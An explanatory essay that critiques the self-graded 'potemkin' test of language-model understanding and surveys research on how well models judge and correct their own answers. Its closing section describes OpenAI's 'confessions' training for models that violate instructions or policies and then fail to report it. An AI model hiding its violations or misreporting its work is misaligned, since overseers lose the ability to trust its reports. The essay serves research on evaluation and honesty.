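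If one altered answer in five is still right, a model that answers every question correctly and judges perfectly will have a potemkin rate of 0.2. The prompt asks for a subtle error, and the subtler the change, the more likely the answer is still right. Even so, one could argue that a model that can't produce a wrong answer on request doesn't fully understand the concept. Mancoridis and colleagues don't report checking how many altered answers were actually wrong.

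Differences in subtlety can also distort comparisons between models. A more capable model may plant errors that are harder for its own judge to detect, and it could then score worse than a weaker model that plants obvious ones.

### Doubling

The doubling makes the failure rates look larger, but there is a reasonable case for it as a correction for guessing. Suppose a judge grades some answers correctly and tosses a coin for the rest. About half of the coin tosses will give the wrong grade, so if 31% of all its grades are wrong, doubling that gives an estimate of how often it guessed, 62%.

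Doubling a judge's error rate to estimate how often it guessed assumes that its errors come from guesses that are right half the time. A lenient judge makes most of its errors in one direction, so doubling them doesn't show how many of its correct grades were lucky. Errors that went uncounted elsewhere don't make the estimate a lower bound either. The doubled figure isn't a share of anything in general, since it would be 2 for a judge that got every grade wrong.

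The reported rate can exceed the share of questions on which anything went wrong. Suppose there are 100 related questions, each with an ordinary and an altered answer. If the judge gets both grades wrong on 31 of them and the model makes no other mistakes, the model failed on 31% of the questions, but the reported rate is 0.62.

The share of questions with at least one disagreement must be between half the reported rate and the full rate. For the nine models overall, that is between 31% and 62% of the related questions. If all the premises hold and every altered answer was wrong, 31% is a valid lower bound on the share of questions with a failure. The true share may well be higher because of missed errors, but the published figures don't show by how much.

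### Would separate figures solve the puzzle?

Separate figures for $d_A$ and $d_B$ would show how much of each potemkin rate the original argument covers, but the paper gives only their sum. Mancoridis and colleagues write that the data, annotations and analysis for their human-labelled benchmark are public. Stanford AIMS Lab's catalogue page for that data, *Potemkin Understanding*, lists defining, classifying, generating, editing and incoherence tasks, but not the self-graded test on MMLU. Anyone with the individual grades from that test could compute the split in minutes, without running a model again.

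The split would also test whether GPT-4o has a high incoherence score but a lower potemkin rate than o3-mini because it is the stricter judge. If so, GPT-4o's rate of 0.46 should consist mainly of ordinary answers it rejected, and o3-mini's 0.66 mainly of planted errors it accepted. With invented numbers, GPT-4o might have $d_A=0.30$ and $d_B=0.16$, and o3-mini $d_A=0.03$ and $d_B=0.63$. GPT-4o would then have the lower overall rate but would reject its own ordinary answers ten times as often as o3-mini does, and those rejections are the only part of the score that the lower-bound argument covers.

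The published rates are equally compatible with the opposite result. If o3-mini rejected a third of its own ordinary answers, leniency could not be the main explanation, and the difficulty of the related questions would become a more likely one.

### Would people do any better?

Even a real error about a concept may not be a potemkin if people who passed the same test would also make it. Some students pass exams by memorising definitions and standard problems.

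Mancoridis and colleagues partly accept this. They write that we might not trust a student who can state the quadratic formula until we have seen the student apply it a few times. They respond with the simulation that used larger keystone sets, in which models still often failed. This shows that testing only a definition was not the whole problem. But nobody gave people the same sequence of tasks, so we can't tell how many people would have failed at the same point.

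The researchers respond to the objection that people would also find the tasks too hard with examples of model errors they selected, some of which are convincing. One model offered "glow" and "leather" as a slant rhyme. GPT-4o correctly defined an uncle as the brother of a nephew's parent, then gave the wrong answer when asked whether a certain family included an uncle and a nephew. The family consisted of Rebecca, her children George, Paul and Justine, and Paul's wife Paulina, so it included no nephew.

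Other examples are less clear. A model was asked for a line that would show the spotlight effect, which is overestimating how much others notice you. It wrote that the speaker feels all eyes are on them, "even though I know they probably aren't". The speaker corrects the overestimate, which gives the researchers some reason to count the line as a failure, but a person who understood the concept could easily write it.

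In another task, a model had to complete "Further ___" to make an anapest, a foot of two unstressed syllables followed by a stressed one. It wrote "than before", which is an anapest by itself, though the whole phrase isn't. It's hard to see what would have worked, since "further" is stressed on the first syllable. A person who understood anapests might well have given the same answer.

Selected examples don't show how common such errors are. Both replies also concern the human-labelled tasks. In the self-graded test, a model has to answer questions that a model wrote and spot errors that a model was told to make subtle. Many people who understand a subject would miss some of those errors.

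The test's entry requirement is also low, since a model has a one in four chance of meeting it by guessing. Requiring three correct answers to seed questions on the same concept would cut that chance to one in 64 and bring the test closer to the theory, with little extra work.

A human baseline would take more work, but the design is simple. People who pass the seed questions would answer the related questions and write altered versions of their own answers. Some time later, they would grade both versions without being told which is which. If their potemkin rate were, say, 0.3, that much of a model's rate would not be evidence that the model misunderstands in an inhuman way.

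## Are the questions a model writes good enough to test it?

Some of the questions a model writes are probably faulty, so people who took the self-graded test would lose some marks for reasons unrelated to the concept. A question can have two reasonable readings, or no right answer. It can test something other than the concept behind the seed question, so a wrong answer is weak evidence that the model misunderstands that concept. It can also be so easy that a model answers it correctly without understanding the concept well, which makes the potemkin rate too low.

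Mancoridis and colleagues didn't prompt the model for questions with a single right answer, and they had no later step to check for one. The only check they reported on the questions was a qualitative check for drift.

### A disagreement without a misunderstanding

Suppose a model is being tested on percentages and writes this question: "Support for a bill was 50% and then rose by 10%. What is it now?" When answering, the model adds 10% of 50 and gets 55%. When grading, it takes the rise to be ten percentage points, gets 60%, and marks the answer incorrect. The question is ambiguous, so a person who understands percentages could give either answer.

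The altered answer can add a second disagreement. When told to introduce a subtle error, the model may well change 55% to 60%, since people often confuse percentages with percentage points. If the judge again treats the increase as ten percentage points, it marks the altered answer correct. Both grades then count as disagreements, although the model hasn't misunderstood anything.

### Questions that share the model's mistake

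A misunderstanding can also prevent disagreements that should occur. In a drug trial, a p-value is the probability of getting a result at least as extreme as the observed one if the drug has no effect. Many people mistake it for the probability that the drug has no effect. Suppose a model makes the same mistake and writes: "A trial of a new drug gave a p-value of 0.03. How likely is it that the drug has no effect?" The p-value alone isn't enough to work that out. The model answers 3% and, as judge, accepts that answer. If the altered answer is 30%, the model rejects it, as expected. It gets a perfect score of 0, although its question, answer and grades are all based on the same mistake.

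The circularity problem is that a model with a false belief has no particular reason to write a question that might expose it. A false belief that affects both answers and grades would be hard to detect with any question, but a good one has a chance. For example, to test for a misunderstanding of p-values, a statistician might ask whether a p-value of 0.03 makes a sugar pill as likely to work as an antibiotic. The misunderstanding then conflicts with something the model probably knows about sugar pills, so the answerer and the judge are more likely to disagree.

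A model may also leave out the parts of a concept that it hasn't learned. If it hasn't learned what "once removed" means, it can write five questions about cousins without using the phrase. Asking the same model to check the questions is unlikely to help much, because it will rate them as good.

### Automated Capability Discovery

Researchers used models to write tests before the potemkin paper. In 2022 Ethan Perez and colleagues used language models to write questions that test how models behave, such as whether they tell users what the users want to hear. In 2023 *Language-Model-as-an-Examiner* used a model both to write questions and to grade other models' answers.

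Lu, Hu and Clune (2025), in *Automated Capability Discovery via Foundation Model Self-Exploration*, also let the model choose what to test. One model, the "scientist", proposes tasks for another, the "subject", and the same model can play both roles. In the main experiment both were GPT-4o, from 2024. Each round works as follows:

1. The scientist receives an earlier task that the subject solved, with summaries of other earlier tasks. It proposes a new "task family", which consists of two tasks that measure the same capability.
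2. It writes the family as a short program containing the instructions and a scoring function. Where the right answer is fixed, the function can check it directly. Otherwise it passes the subject's answer to a GPT-4o judge, along with any criteria the scientist wants to add.
3. The subject tries the tasks, and the scientist sees the result. It can revise the family up to five times to correct mistakes or change the difficulty.
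4. GPT-4o compares the family with the five most similar ones so far and keeps it only if it is "interestingly new".
5. The subject attempts the tasks five times, and the family counts as a success if at least 60% of the attempts pass.

The run kept 1,330 families of tasks after 5,000 rounds, on subjects from logic puzzles to contracts. It cost about $450, or 34 cents per family kept. GPT-4o succeeded on about 89% of the families. Its lowest success rate for any group of tasks was 55%, in advanced mathematics.

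Lu and colleagues asked crowd workers who had used language models to validate the tasks, and the workers rated 92.2% of the tasks clear and valid. However, the workers checked only whether the instructions made sense and fitted the task description and the capability, so a task could pass without having one right answer.

In one example from the paper, GPT-4o had to take the sentence "The quick brown fox jumps over the lazy dog", reverse the order of the words, capitalise each word and then replace "dog" with "cat". It did the first two steps but left "Dog" in place. Lu and colleagues present this as a puzzling failure to follow simple instructions. But after the second step the sentence contains "Dog", so a case-sensitive search for "dog" would find nothing to replace. GPT-4o's output is correct on a literal reading, though most people would probably have written "Cat".

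One of the paper's surprising successes has the opposite problem. The task was to describe a solid from its front, side and top views. Taken literally, the front view is 7 units high, with a 3-unit triangle on top of a 4-unit square, but the side view is only 5 units high, so no solid fits both. GPT-4o passed with an answer that described a square pyramid and gave its height as 3 units and the object's total height as 5.

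Other failures are clear. When asked to start from 5, add 3, multiply by 2 and subtract 4, GPT-4o answered 10 instead of 12.

### How well the automated grades matched human ones

The same crowd workers judged whether GPT-4o had completed each task. The automated grades had an F1 score of 0.86 against the workers' judgments, which combines precision (the share of answers the automated grading passed that the workers also thought were right) and recall (the share of answers the workers thought were right that the automated grading also passed). The automated grades were slightly too generous.

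An F1 score can be high because most answers are right. When F1 is calculated in the usual way, with right answers as the positive class, a judge that passed every answer would also score 0.86 if people marked about 75% of them as right. The score alone therefore doesn't show that the judge can spot wrong answers.

The results for hard tasks are more worrying. The judge's pass rate was similar at every level of difficulty, while the success rate according to the crowd workers fell steeply as tasks got harder. Either the judge missed errors in hard tasks or the workers, who had at most two minutes per task, saw errors that weren't there. Experts with more time could determine which.

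Some of the judge's errors may come from the way a task was set up. In one task, the judge failed GPT-4o even though it had correctly calculated the volume of a truncated cone. The instructions called for a detailed solution with all the steps, but the judge receives only what the subject writes after "Answer:", and GPT-4o had put only the result there.

Lu and colleagues also tried Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the scientist, with GPT-4o still as the subject. Claude produced 2,873 families, many of them more abstract, with topics such as "quantum-inspired" models of language. So two models can write quite different tests for the same subject. Using several models to write the questions would reduce the circularity problem, at least where they don't share a misunderstanding.

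### How many questions fail inspection?

*YourBench* (2025) reports a more detailed human check. Its tool has language models write test questions from documents the user supplies. After automatic filters had removed some bad questions, three of twenty trained annotators checked each of 2,000 questions written by models from 2024 and early 2025. A question was valid only if a majority found it clear, sensible and answerable from the document alone. About 85% passed. Common faults were ambiguity and a need for outside knowledge.

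That second fault wouldn't matter in the potemkin procedure, which doesn't use a document. But that procedure also has no filters, and no document to guide the questions. So 15% is only a rough estimate of how many related questions are faulty.

It still helps estimate how much faulty questions could add to a potemkin rate. Suppose 15% of the related questions have two readings, the model is equally likely to choose either one in each role, and it makes no other mistakes. It then rejects 7.5% of its ordinary answers. If each altered answer is right on the other reading and the judge sticks to one reading per question, it also accepts 7.5% of the altered answers, which gives a potemkin rate of 0.15. The rate would also be 0.15 if those questions had no right answer and the judge rejected everything. In either case, faulty questions would account for about a quarter of the reported overall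 rate of 0.62.

Invalid questions don't seem to explain the differences in potemkin rate between models either. In *YourBench*, 91% of the questions by Gemini 2.0 Flash and 90% of those by DeepSeek-V3 were valid. The two models' potemkin rates are much further apart, at 0.86 and 0.38. This comparison assumes that the questions the two models write from MMLU are also similar in quality.

A model that writes more valid questions may write less informative ones. OpenAI's o3-mini wrote the highest share of valid questions, 96%, but its questions were also the least varied, and the researchers suggest that it stuck to routine ones. Qwen2.5 32B wrote the most varied questions, and 81% of them were valid. A developer who chooses a model to write questions based only on validity may therefore end up with an easy test.

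Faulty questions may distort a ranking of models less than they distort a measured failure rate. *YourBench* also generated new questions for seven MMLU subjects and tested eight models from 2023 and 2024 on them. The models' average scores differed from those on the original questions, but their order was the same. Agreement was much weaker in individual subjects, with a rank correlation of 0.30 across all pairs of model and subject.

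In newer benchmarks, getting a usable question can take several drafts. In *A Benchmark for LLM's Understanding of Middle School and High School Science* (2026), an automated pipeline rejected and regenerated 4,433 questions (about 80% of all candidates) to get 1,078 for middle school, and 1,770 (about 60%) to get 1,150 for high school. These rates depend on how strict the pipeline was and don't reflect expert judgment. The totals exclude another 45 middle school and 44 high school questions that the researchers dropped because the judge models disagreed about them.

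*ChemExplain* (2026), a benchmark for explanations in chemistry, had experts and a model judge rate the same questions. The experts rated 600 questions that the judge had accepted. The average rating was 4.53, and every question passed the threshold of 4.0. The experts also rated 60 questions that the judge had rejected, without knowing its decision, and the average was 3.68 from both the experts and the judge. This suggests that a recent model can apply a quality standard about as strictly as experts do. But equal averages don't show that the experts and the judge objected to the same questions.

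### Errors in the seed questions

MMLU, which supplies the seed questions, has more errors in some subjects than in others. *Are We Done with MMLU?* estimates that about 6.5% of all MMLU questions have errors, but the rate was 57% among the virology questions checked and more than 20% among those in logical fallacies and in college chemistry. The virology errors were mostly wrong answer keys, followed by unclear questions. Many law questions are based on American law but don't mention it.

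A wrong answer key affects only which seed questions a model passes, because the model doesn't see the key when it writes the related questions. But it does see the seed question, and if that is unclear, it may write unclear questions too.

Many faulty virology questions would survive as seed questions even though a model has to match the answer key. The May 2024 version of GPT-4o scored 60% on the subject as a whole and 91% on the sound questions, which make up 43% of the set. Assuming that both scores come from a similar mix of questions, sound questions account for about 39 of the 60 points and faulty questions for the other 21, so roughly a third of the virology questions GPT-4o passed were faulty. Virology is the worst case, and researchers could avoid the problem by taking seed questions from the corrected subset of MMLU.

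### Who should check the questions?

Experts can repair a question as well as reject it. *IslamicTurathBench* (2026), a test of knowledge of Islamic scholarship, used AI-assisted prompting to draft questions, and experts decided which to keep. They checked that each question had one correct answer and didn't depend on hidden context. Where scholars legitimately disagree, the question had to name the source, school or scholar whose view counted as correct. Adding the words "percentage points" would be enough to repair the polling question above in the same way.

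Expert review is expensive, so researchers have tried using models as reviewers. In 2024, *Are We Done with MMLU?* tested whether four models could find the faulty questions in MMLU, and the results were poor. Claude 3 Opus with access to Wikipedia passages did best. It found 83% of the errors, but its F1 score of 0.29 implies that most of its flags were false alarms.

*Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (2025) had more success with OpenAI's o1, a reasoning model from late 2024. The researchers gave it the first 100 questions of GSM8K, a benchmark of school mathematics problems, together with the answer key and sample responses. Human inspection found about 30 of the questions invalid, and the paper puts o1's precision in identifying such questions at 98%. (A single run on these questions couldn't produce that figure, since one false flag alongside 30 correct ones already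 brings precision down to 97%. It may be an average, or the share of all 100 questions that o1 classified correctly.)

GSM8K was an easier test than MMLU, though. Of the 30 faults, 28 were in the automatic grading of answers, such as failing to recognise an equivalent answer. Of the other two, one was an ambiguous question and one was a wrong answer key, so this is weak evidence that o1 can recognise an ambiguous question. A reviewer of self-graded tests would also have no answer key to compare with.

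### What filtering does to the rate

Discarding questions changes what a failure rate measures. The table lists common filters.

| Filter | What it discards | What the final rate describes |
|---|---|---|
| Answerability check | Questions with no definite answer, often relative to a given text | Failures on questions with a known basis for the answer |
| Relevance check | Questions about something else | Failures on the concept, as the checker understands it |
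| Agreement check | Questions on which several judges disagree | Failures on questions that the judges find clear-cut |
| Precondition | Questions derived from a seed question the model got wrong | Failures of a model that has passed the entry test |
| Difficulty filter | Questions that strong models get right | Failures on the harder remainder |

A filter may not fully check what it is meant to check. *YourBench* tests whether a question is answerable by requiring the model to quote the passages that support its answer, then using software to compare the quotations with the document. This catches invented quotations but not real ones that fail to support the answer.

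Strict filters also discard good questions. In *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* (2026), a model judge checks questions that the researchers made by negating existing ones, and discards any that fail one or more of three criteria. If each criterion wrongly excluded 5% of good questions, independently of the others, the filter would discard 14% of them. Random losses wouldn't matter much, but long and difficult questions are probably more likely to fail.

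Researchers could remove many ambiguous questions by asking the model each question several times and dropping those on which its answers vary. This agreement check is risky in self-grading, since it would also drop questions on which the answers vary because the model doesn't understand the concept. Removing either kind of question would lower the potemkin rate. To avoid this problem, people or a different model could decide which questions are ambiguous without seeing the answers.

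The precondition makes comparisons between models harder. A weaker model will tend to pass only the easier seed questions and then write its related questions about easier material. Comparing models only on seed questions that all of them passed would reduce this problem.

Filtering out easy questions can raise the share of questions with wrong answer keys. *HeurekaBench* (2026), a benchmark for AI systems that assist scientists, discards multiple-choice questions that GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 (from 2025) both answer correctly, in order to remove those a model can answer from memory. But models also tend to disagree with the key when the key is wrong, so the filter keeps a larger share of the faulty questions than of the sound ones. Suppose 50 out of 1,000 questions are faulty, and both models match the key on 80% of the sound questions and 20% of the faulty ones. The filter keeps 190 sound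 questions and 40 faulty ones, so the faulty share rises from 5% to 17%. *HeurekaBench* follows this step with a manual check for invented content, duplicates and questions based on unvalidated findings.

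## Can a model tell when its own answer is wrong?

Even if every related question is sound, a self-graded test needs a judge that can tell right answers from wrong ones. People usually expect a model to manage this because checking an answer is easier than finding one, but for many questions it isn't. Finding two prime numbers whose product is 8,633 takes some work, while anyone can multiply 89 by 97 to check an answer. But to reject "James Monroe" as the third president of the United States, you more or less have to know that it was Thomas Jefferson, which is enough to answer the question yourself.

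### Asking a model how sure it is

Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, tested how well models assess their own answers. They used Anthropic models, the largest with 52 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). A model answered a question, then saw the question with its answer and had to choose between "(A) True" and "(B) False". The researchers recorded the probability the model gave to "(A)", which they call P(True). The questions covered trivia, arithmetic, school mathematics, programming and guessing the last word of a passage.

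The models could partly tell their right answers from their wrong ones. When the largest model gave an answer a P(True) above 50%, that answer was far more likely to be right than its average answer. This advantage grew with model size, which the researchers take as a sign that models improve faster at checking answers than at producing them.

The probabilities themselves were less reliable. A model is calibrated if about 70% of the answers it gives a 70% probability are right, and likewise for other percentages. The largest model was well calibrated when the proposed answers came from multiple-choice tests, but poorly calibrated on its own answers when the prompt had no worked examples. In that case, P(True) was typically close to 50%, so a one-word verdict sampled from it would be nearly random. Adding worked examples mainly improved calibration and did less to help the model separate right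 answers from wrong ones.

It also helped to show the model five answers it had sampled for the same question before asking about one of them. This worked well for short answers but less well for programs and mathematical solutions.

These results don't show how the model separated its answers. It could have given a low P(True) to any answer to a hard question. On a mixed set of questions, that would pick out many wrong answers, even if the model couldn't tell a right answer to a given question from a wrong one.

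### Picking the best of its own answers

Recognising hard questions doesn't help in the test by Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *SELF-[IN]CORRECT*. A model answered each question several times, then picked its best answer. The researchers compared the score of that pick with the score of a random choice from the same answers. They tested 14 models from 2023 and 2024 on mathematics, trivia, questions that invite common misconceptions, and following instructions.

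The model's pick was significantly better than a random one in only two comparisons, both on trivia, where GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 2 70B gained two or three points. GPT-4 Turbo scored 79.9% on trivia with a random answer and 80.1% with its own pick. Llama 2 7B's score fell from 37.1% with a random answer to 20.2% with its own pick.

The models' high accuracy weakens this evidence against self-grading. Picking can help only if the answers differ in quality, and GPT-4 Turbo already solved 93.6% of the mathematics problems when one of its answers was chosen at random. Stronger models also tended to gain more from picking than weaker ones. But if a model could reliably recognise its own errors, we would expect larger gains on trivia, where a fifth of GPT-4 Turbo's answers were wrong.

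The models picked more accurately when the researchers replaced wrong answers with obviously wrong ones, for example by multiplying a number by 100. Models can apparently spot errors that they would be unlikely to make.

### Right answers, wrong verdicts

In September 2023, ChatGPT answered "15" when asked for 7 + 8, but answered "False" when asked whether 7 + 8 = 15. In *Benchmarking and Improving Generator-Validator Consistency of LMs*, Li, Shrivastava and colleagues (2023) used this example to introduce a measure of answerer-judge consistency. For some tasks, they asked the model for a right answer and a wrong one, then had it judge whether each was correct. For others, it chose between two texts shown in random order. Both designs serve the same purpose as the altered answers in the potemkin test, because a judge that always answers "correct" scores only 50%.

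On average, GPT-4 was consistent 75.8% of the time and GPT-3.5 79.1%, but consistency varied widely between tasks. GPT-4 scored 95.3% on trivia and 94.3% on rewriting a text in a given style. It scored only 75.6% on addition and subtraction, and 62% on a puzzle that required changing one number in an equation to get a new result. Arithmetic and the puzzle have definite answers, so ambiguity doesn't explain the low scores. On a task about which of two conflicting instructions to follow, GPT-4 scored 52%, barely above chance.

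If we double GPT-4's average share of inconsistent cases, as Mancoridis and colleagues do, we get 0.48. Two years later, its successor GPT-4o had a potemkin rate of 0.46. The tasks are too different for a real comparison, but both figures are much higher than we would expect if judging were easy.

*The Generative AI Paradox* (West et al., 2023) compared GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with people on 13 language datasets. The models wrote a response and, in a separate version of the task, picked the correct response from a list. Crowd workers rated the written responses and also did the picking task. On 10 of the datasets, at least one model did better than people at writing and worse at picking, and on 7 of those, both models did.

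How often GPT-4 picked the correct option depended heavily on how subtle the errors in the other options were. In a task about news summaries, it chose the correct summary every time when the alternatives were about something else, but only 19% of the time when they were subtly wrong. People were consistently accurate in both cases. The altered answers in the potemkin test are also supposed to be subtly wrong, so a judge could miss many of them even if it never made such errors itself.

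West and colleagues also had the models answer questions about texts they had written. In one example, GPT-4 wrote a story in which three friends spend years sketching designs for a house, then said they had sketched only one. The researchers assumed that people could answer such questions about their own writing, but did not test this.

### Missed errors and false alarms

Kim and colleagues (2024), in *The Generative AI Paradox in Evaluation*, report missed errors and false alarms separately. In December 2023 they had GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Google's PaLM 2 answer 905 trivia questions. They graded the answers by hand, then had the models grade answers, including those of a weaker open model, Vicuna 13B. The table covers only questions that the grading model had answered correctly. Most or all of the graded answers came from other models. The percentages are calculated from the paper's counts.

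| Judge | Wrong answers it marked incorrect (sensitivity) | Right answers it marked correct (specificity) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 460 of 578 (80%) | 1,302 of 1,658 (79%) |
| GPT-3.5 | 102 of 323 (32%) | 1,361 of 1,589 (86%) |
| PaLM 2 | 51 of 313 (16%) | 1,450 of 1,600 (91%) |

PaLM 2 accepted five out of six wrong answers to questions that it had answered correctly, so a gap in knowledge can't explain these mistakes. GPT-4 rejected most of the wrong answers but also a fifth of the right ones.

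GPT-4 and PaLM 2 accepted right answers almost as often when they had answered the question wrongly themselves as when they had answered it correctly. GPT-4 accepted 35 of 45 right answers from other models (78%) on questions it had got wrong, compared with 79% on questions it had got right. For PaLM 2 the shares were 89% and 91%. GPT-3.5 had a larger gap, 73% against 86%. GPT-4 may have recognised answers that it couldn't produce, as people often recognise a name they couldn't recall. Leniency is a simpler explanation for PaLM 2, which accepted most wrong answers too.

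Oh and colleagues also report how often the models rejected their own answers, counting "partially correct" and "I don't know" as rejections: 7.7% for GPT-4, 18% for GPT-3.5 and about 4% for PaLM 2. These percentages may cover all of a model's answers, although the wording suggests they cover only the right ones, which would make them false-alarm rates. GPT-3.5's 18% includes 141 verdicts of "I don't know", but 18% of the roughly 715 questions it answered correctly is only 129. If the percentages do cover all answers, PaLM 2 rejected about 4% of its answers when 34% were wrong, so it missed more than 85% of its errors.

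### Why a model's own errors are hard for it to catch

There are several explanations for these results, and they predict different things about a self-graded test.

The first explanation is that a model is unlikely to give an answer it would easily recognise as wrong, so the errors left for it to judge are mostly ones that seem about as plausible to it as the right answer. Kadavath and colleagues describe such answers as lying close to the model's decision boundary. They support this with their finding that models of every size could classify the answers of smaller models more easily than those of larger ones. The results of Jiang and colleagues with obviously wrong answers also fit this explanation, which predicts that a judge will catch planted errors more often than its own.

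A model may also be overconfident about its own answers, which Kadavath and colleagues mention as an alternative. An overconfident model would miss errors even when it had enough information to doubt its answer. But when given no worked examples, their models typically gave P(True) values near 50%, which looks more like indecision than overconfidence.

Asking a model for an answer and asking it to grade one are also different prompts, and a model can learn to respond to them from different kinds of text. That would explain how ChatGPT could add 7 and 8 correctly but reject the sum, and how PaLM 2 could answer a question correctly but accept a wrong answer to it. Changing the grading prompt or the training should reduce some of these failures.

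A gap in knowledge is harder to fix. If a model has learned that Monroe was the third president, rewording the grading prompt will not supply the correct fact.

### Self-correction and its blind spot

Research on self-correction, in which a model revises its own answer, faces the same problem, because a model must detect an error before it can fix it. The 2024 survey *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* found that self-correction works in tasks where reliable external feedback is available. It also lists studies in which models failed to detect their own mistakes under certain conditions.

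Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, set up an experiment to separate errors that a model can't correct from errors that it could correct but doesn't. He put the same error either in the user's message or in the beginning of the model's own reply. When a user wrote that 1 + 1 is 3, a model would explain that it is 2. When "The answer is 3" stood at the start of its own reply, the model simply stopped there. The blind spot is the proportion by which accuracy falls when the error moves into the model's reply:

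$$\text{blind spot} = 1-\frac{\text{accuracy with the error in the model's reply}}{\text{accuracy with the error in the user's message}}$$

Tsui measured a model's "blind spot", the percentage by which its rate of right answers falls when an error is in its own reply instead of the user's message. The average was 64.5% for 14 open models that weren't trained as reasoning models. With a blind spot of that size, a model that reaches the right answer in 80% of cases when the user makes the error would reach it in 28.4% when the error is its own. Among the closed models, the blind spot was 52.5% for Claude 3.5 Haiku (2024) and 41.4% for Claude Sonnet 4 (2025).

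Self-grading in a separate query should avoid this blind spot, since the model receives the answer as text from outside. *Cross-Context Review* (a March 2026 paper) recommends reviewing work in a fresh session for this reason, although it doesn't measure the blind spot. It also cites evidence that trying to correct answers can turn right ones into wrong ones.

But the fresh query recovers only a small part of what a model misses. The errors in Tsui's main experiment were planted or came from other models. He also collected errors that models had made themselves and left uncorrected, and presented these to them as outside text. The models corrected between 4.3% and 10.8% of them. Tsui treats this as a lower bound on the share of errors they had the knowledge to catch. A judge might catch more, because it may recognise an error without being able to fix it, while these models had to reach the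 right answer. Still, the result suggests that a model will miss most of the errors left in its answer when it looks a second time.

### Do reasoning models check themselves better?

Reasoning models had almost no blind spot in Tsui's tests, and some corrected planted errors slightly more often in their own replies than in the user's message. Several of the models can run with or without a reasoning phase, which allows a direct comparison. Qwen3-32B, released in 2025, recovered from errors in its own reply in 4.5% of cases without reasoning and 89.4% with it.

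Most of the difference seems to come from whether a model tends to recheck what it has written. When Tsui added the word "Wait" after the error, Qwen3-32B, run without a reasoning phase, recovered in 79.3% of cases. Across the 14 models, adding "Wait" reduced the blind spot by 89.3%. Words like this were almost absent from the ordinary training data he examined, where the median example contained none, but the median example contained 30 in one collection of text written by reasoning models and 170 in another. Training Llama 3.1 8B on 5,306 examples from the first collection reduced its blind spot by 76%.

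Tsui also found a cause inside two small models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. He averaged the difference in their internal activity between the two positions of the error. When he subtracted this difference while a model was processing an error in its own reply, the model corrected the error more often. "Wait" hardly changed the activity in that direction, so it must work in some other way. *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation* (July 2026) proposes a formal model of why the blind spot arises and when such prompts overcome it.

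A reasoning model can find and fix errors before it gives its final answer, so the errors left for it to grade are the ones it missed while checking. It may therefore give fewer wrong answers but catch a smaller share of them when it grades itself. That would fit the finding that the reasoning models in the potemkin test, all from 2024 and early 2025, had no clear advantage over the other models. Their leniency towards planted errors would also explain this finding.

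### Training a model to agree with itself

Inconsistency is easy to measure without an answer key, so researchers have tried to reduce it through training. Li and colleagues collected answers and verdicts from Alpaca 30B, an open model from 2023, and trained the model on only the consistent pairs. Consistency rose from 60% to 93%, but the accuracy of the model's verdicts improved by only 6.3%. Much of the new agreement must therefore have involved wrong answers or wrong verdicts.

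*RankAlign* (Rodriguez, Ding and colleagues, 2025) used a stricter measure. It compared many possible answers to each question, including ones the model would rarely give, to check whether the model was more likely to approve the answers it was more likely to produce. Gemma 2 2B, a small model from 2024, gave "fruit" as the most likely ending to a sentence about what kind of thing olives are, but answered "no" when asked whether olives are fruit.

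RankAlign trains the judge to rank answers in the same order as the answerer. On three models with 2 or 3 billion parameters, it raised the correlation between the two by an average of 31.8 points, where 100 is perfect agreement. However, accuracy did not always improve with agreement. When Gemma 2 2B picked synonyms that fit a sentence, the correlation rose from 58 to 77, but the accuracy of the answerer's own ranking fell from 78% to 51%. The judge separated right answers from wrong ones about as well as before.

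A low correlation can also have an innocent cause. Rodriguez, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Improving LLMs via Validator-to-Generator Alignment*, point out that "heart attack" and "myocardial infarction" may be equally correct, but a model will usually say "heart attack". They derive how the two roles should be related in a rational agent:

$$\frac{p_V}{1-p_V}=\frac{p_G}{p_{G'}}\cdot r$$

Here $p_V$ is the probability the judge assigns to the answer being right. The model gives the answer with probability $p_G$ when asked for a right answer and with probability $p_{G'}$ when asked for a wrong one. The factor $r$ corrects for any difference in how readily the model uses the answer's wording in the two cases, and the researchers assume $r$ is close to 1.

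Suppose an agent is 90% sure that oganesson is a noble gas. If it believes oganesson is one, it names oganesson in 1% of its replies to a request for a noble gas. If it believes oganesson isn't one, it names oganesson in 1% of its replies to a request for something that isn't a noble gas. Then $p_G$ is 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.009 and $p_{G'}$ is 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001. The 1% that reflects the word's rarity cancels out when we divide them, leaving a ratio of 9, which is the odds for a 90% probability.

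A simpler correction for word frequency, which required no training, raised the correlation for Gemma 2 9B on an instruction-following task from 16 to 44. Some of the apparent inconsistency was a preference for common wording. The researchers then trained models from 2024 to 2026 to make their answers agree with their corrected judgements. This improved the answerer's ranking of right and wrong answers without reducing the judge's accuracy. But the researchers had selected tasks on which the judge was already reasonably good, and part of the training data had correct labels, so the results don't show that a model can improve using only its own judgement.

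This method prompts the model for a wrong answer, much as the potemkin test prompts it for an altered one. The researchers acknowledge that developers rarely train models to give wrong answers on purpose, and that the resulting probabilities may be unreliable. The same concern applies to planted errors.

### Training a model to report its failures

Another approach is to train a model on its record of right and wrong answers. Kadavath and colleagues had their largest model answer each trivia question 30 times, then trained it to predict from the question alone how likely it was to answer correctly. They measured how often it gave a higher prediction to a question it usually got right than to one it usually got wrong; random guessing would score 0.5. The model scored 0.86 on new trivia questions but only 0.62 on school mathematics, which rose to 0.75 when the training also included arithmetic,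 programming and questions that ask for the last word of a passage. A model can evidently learn to predict which questions it will get right, but this ability carries over only partly to other subjects. The method also needs an answer key for the training questions.

OpenAI has tried something similar for misconduct. According to the article *Teaching Models to Tell the Truth*, Manas Joglekar, Jeremy Chen, Gabriel Wu and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-5 Thinking, a 2025 model, to confess when it had violated instructions or policies. The model first answers as usual. In response to a further message, it then writes a report listing the task's explicit and implicit requirements, analysing whether its answer met them, and stating what it was uncertain about, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Unveils ‘Confessions’ Method to Make AI Models Honest*.

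In training, the model had to produce such a report about a quarter of the time, according to ML Safety Newsletter's *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions*. The reward for the report depended only on its honesty, so the model lost no reward by admitting to a bad answer.

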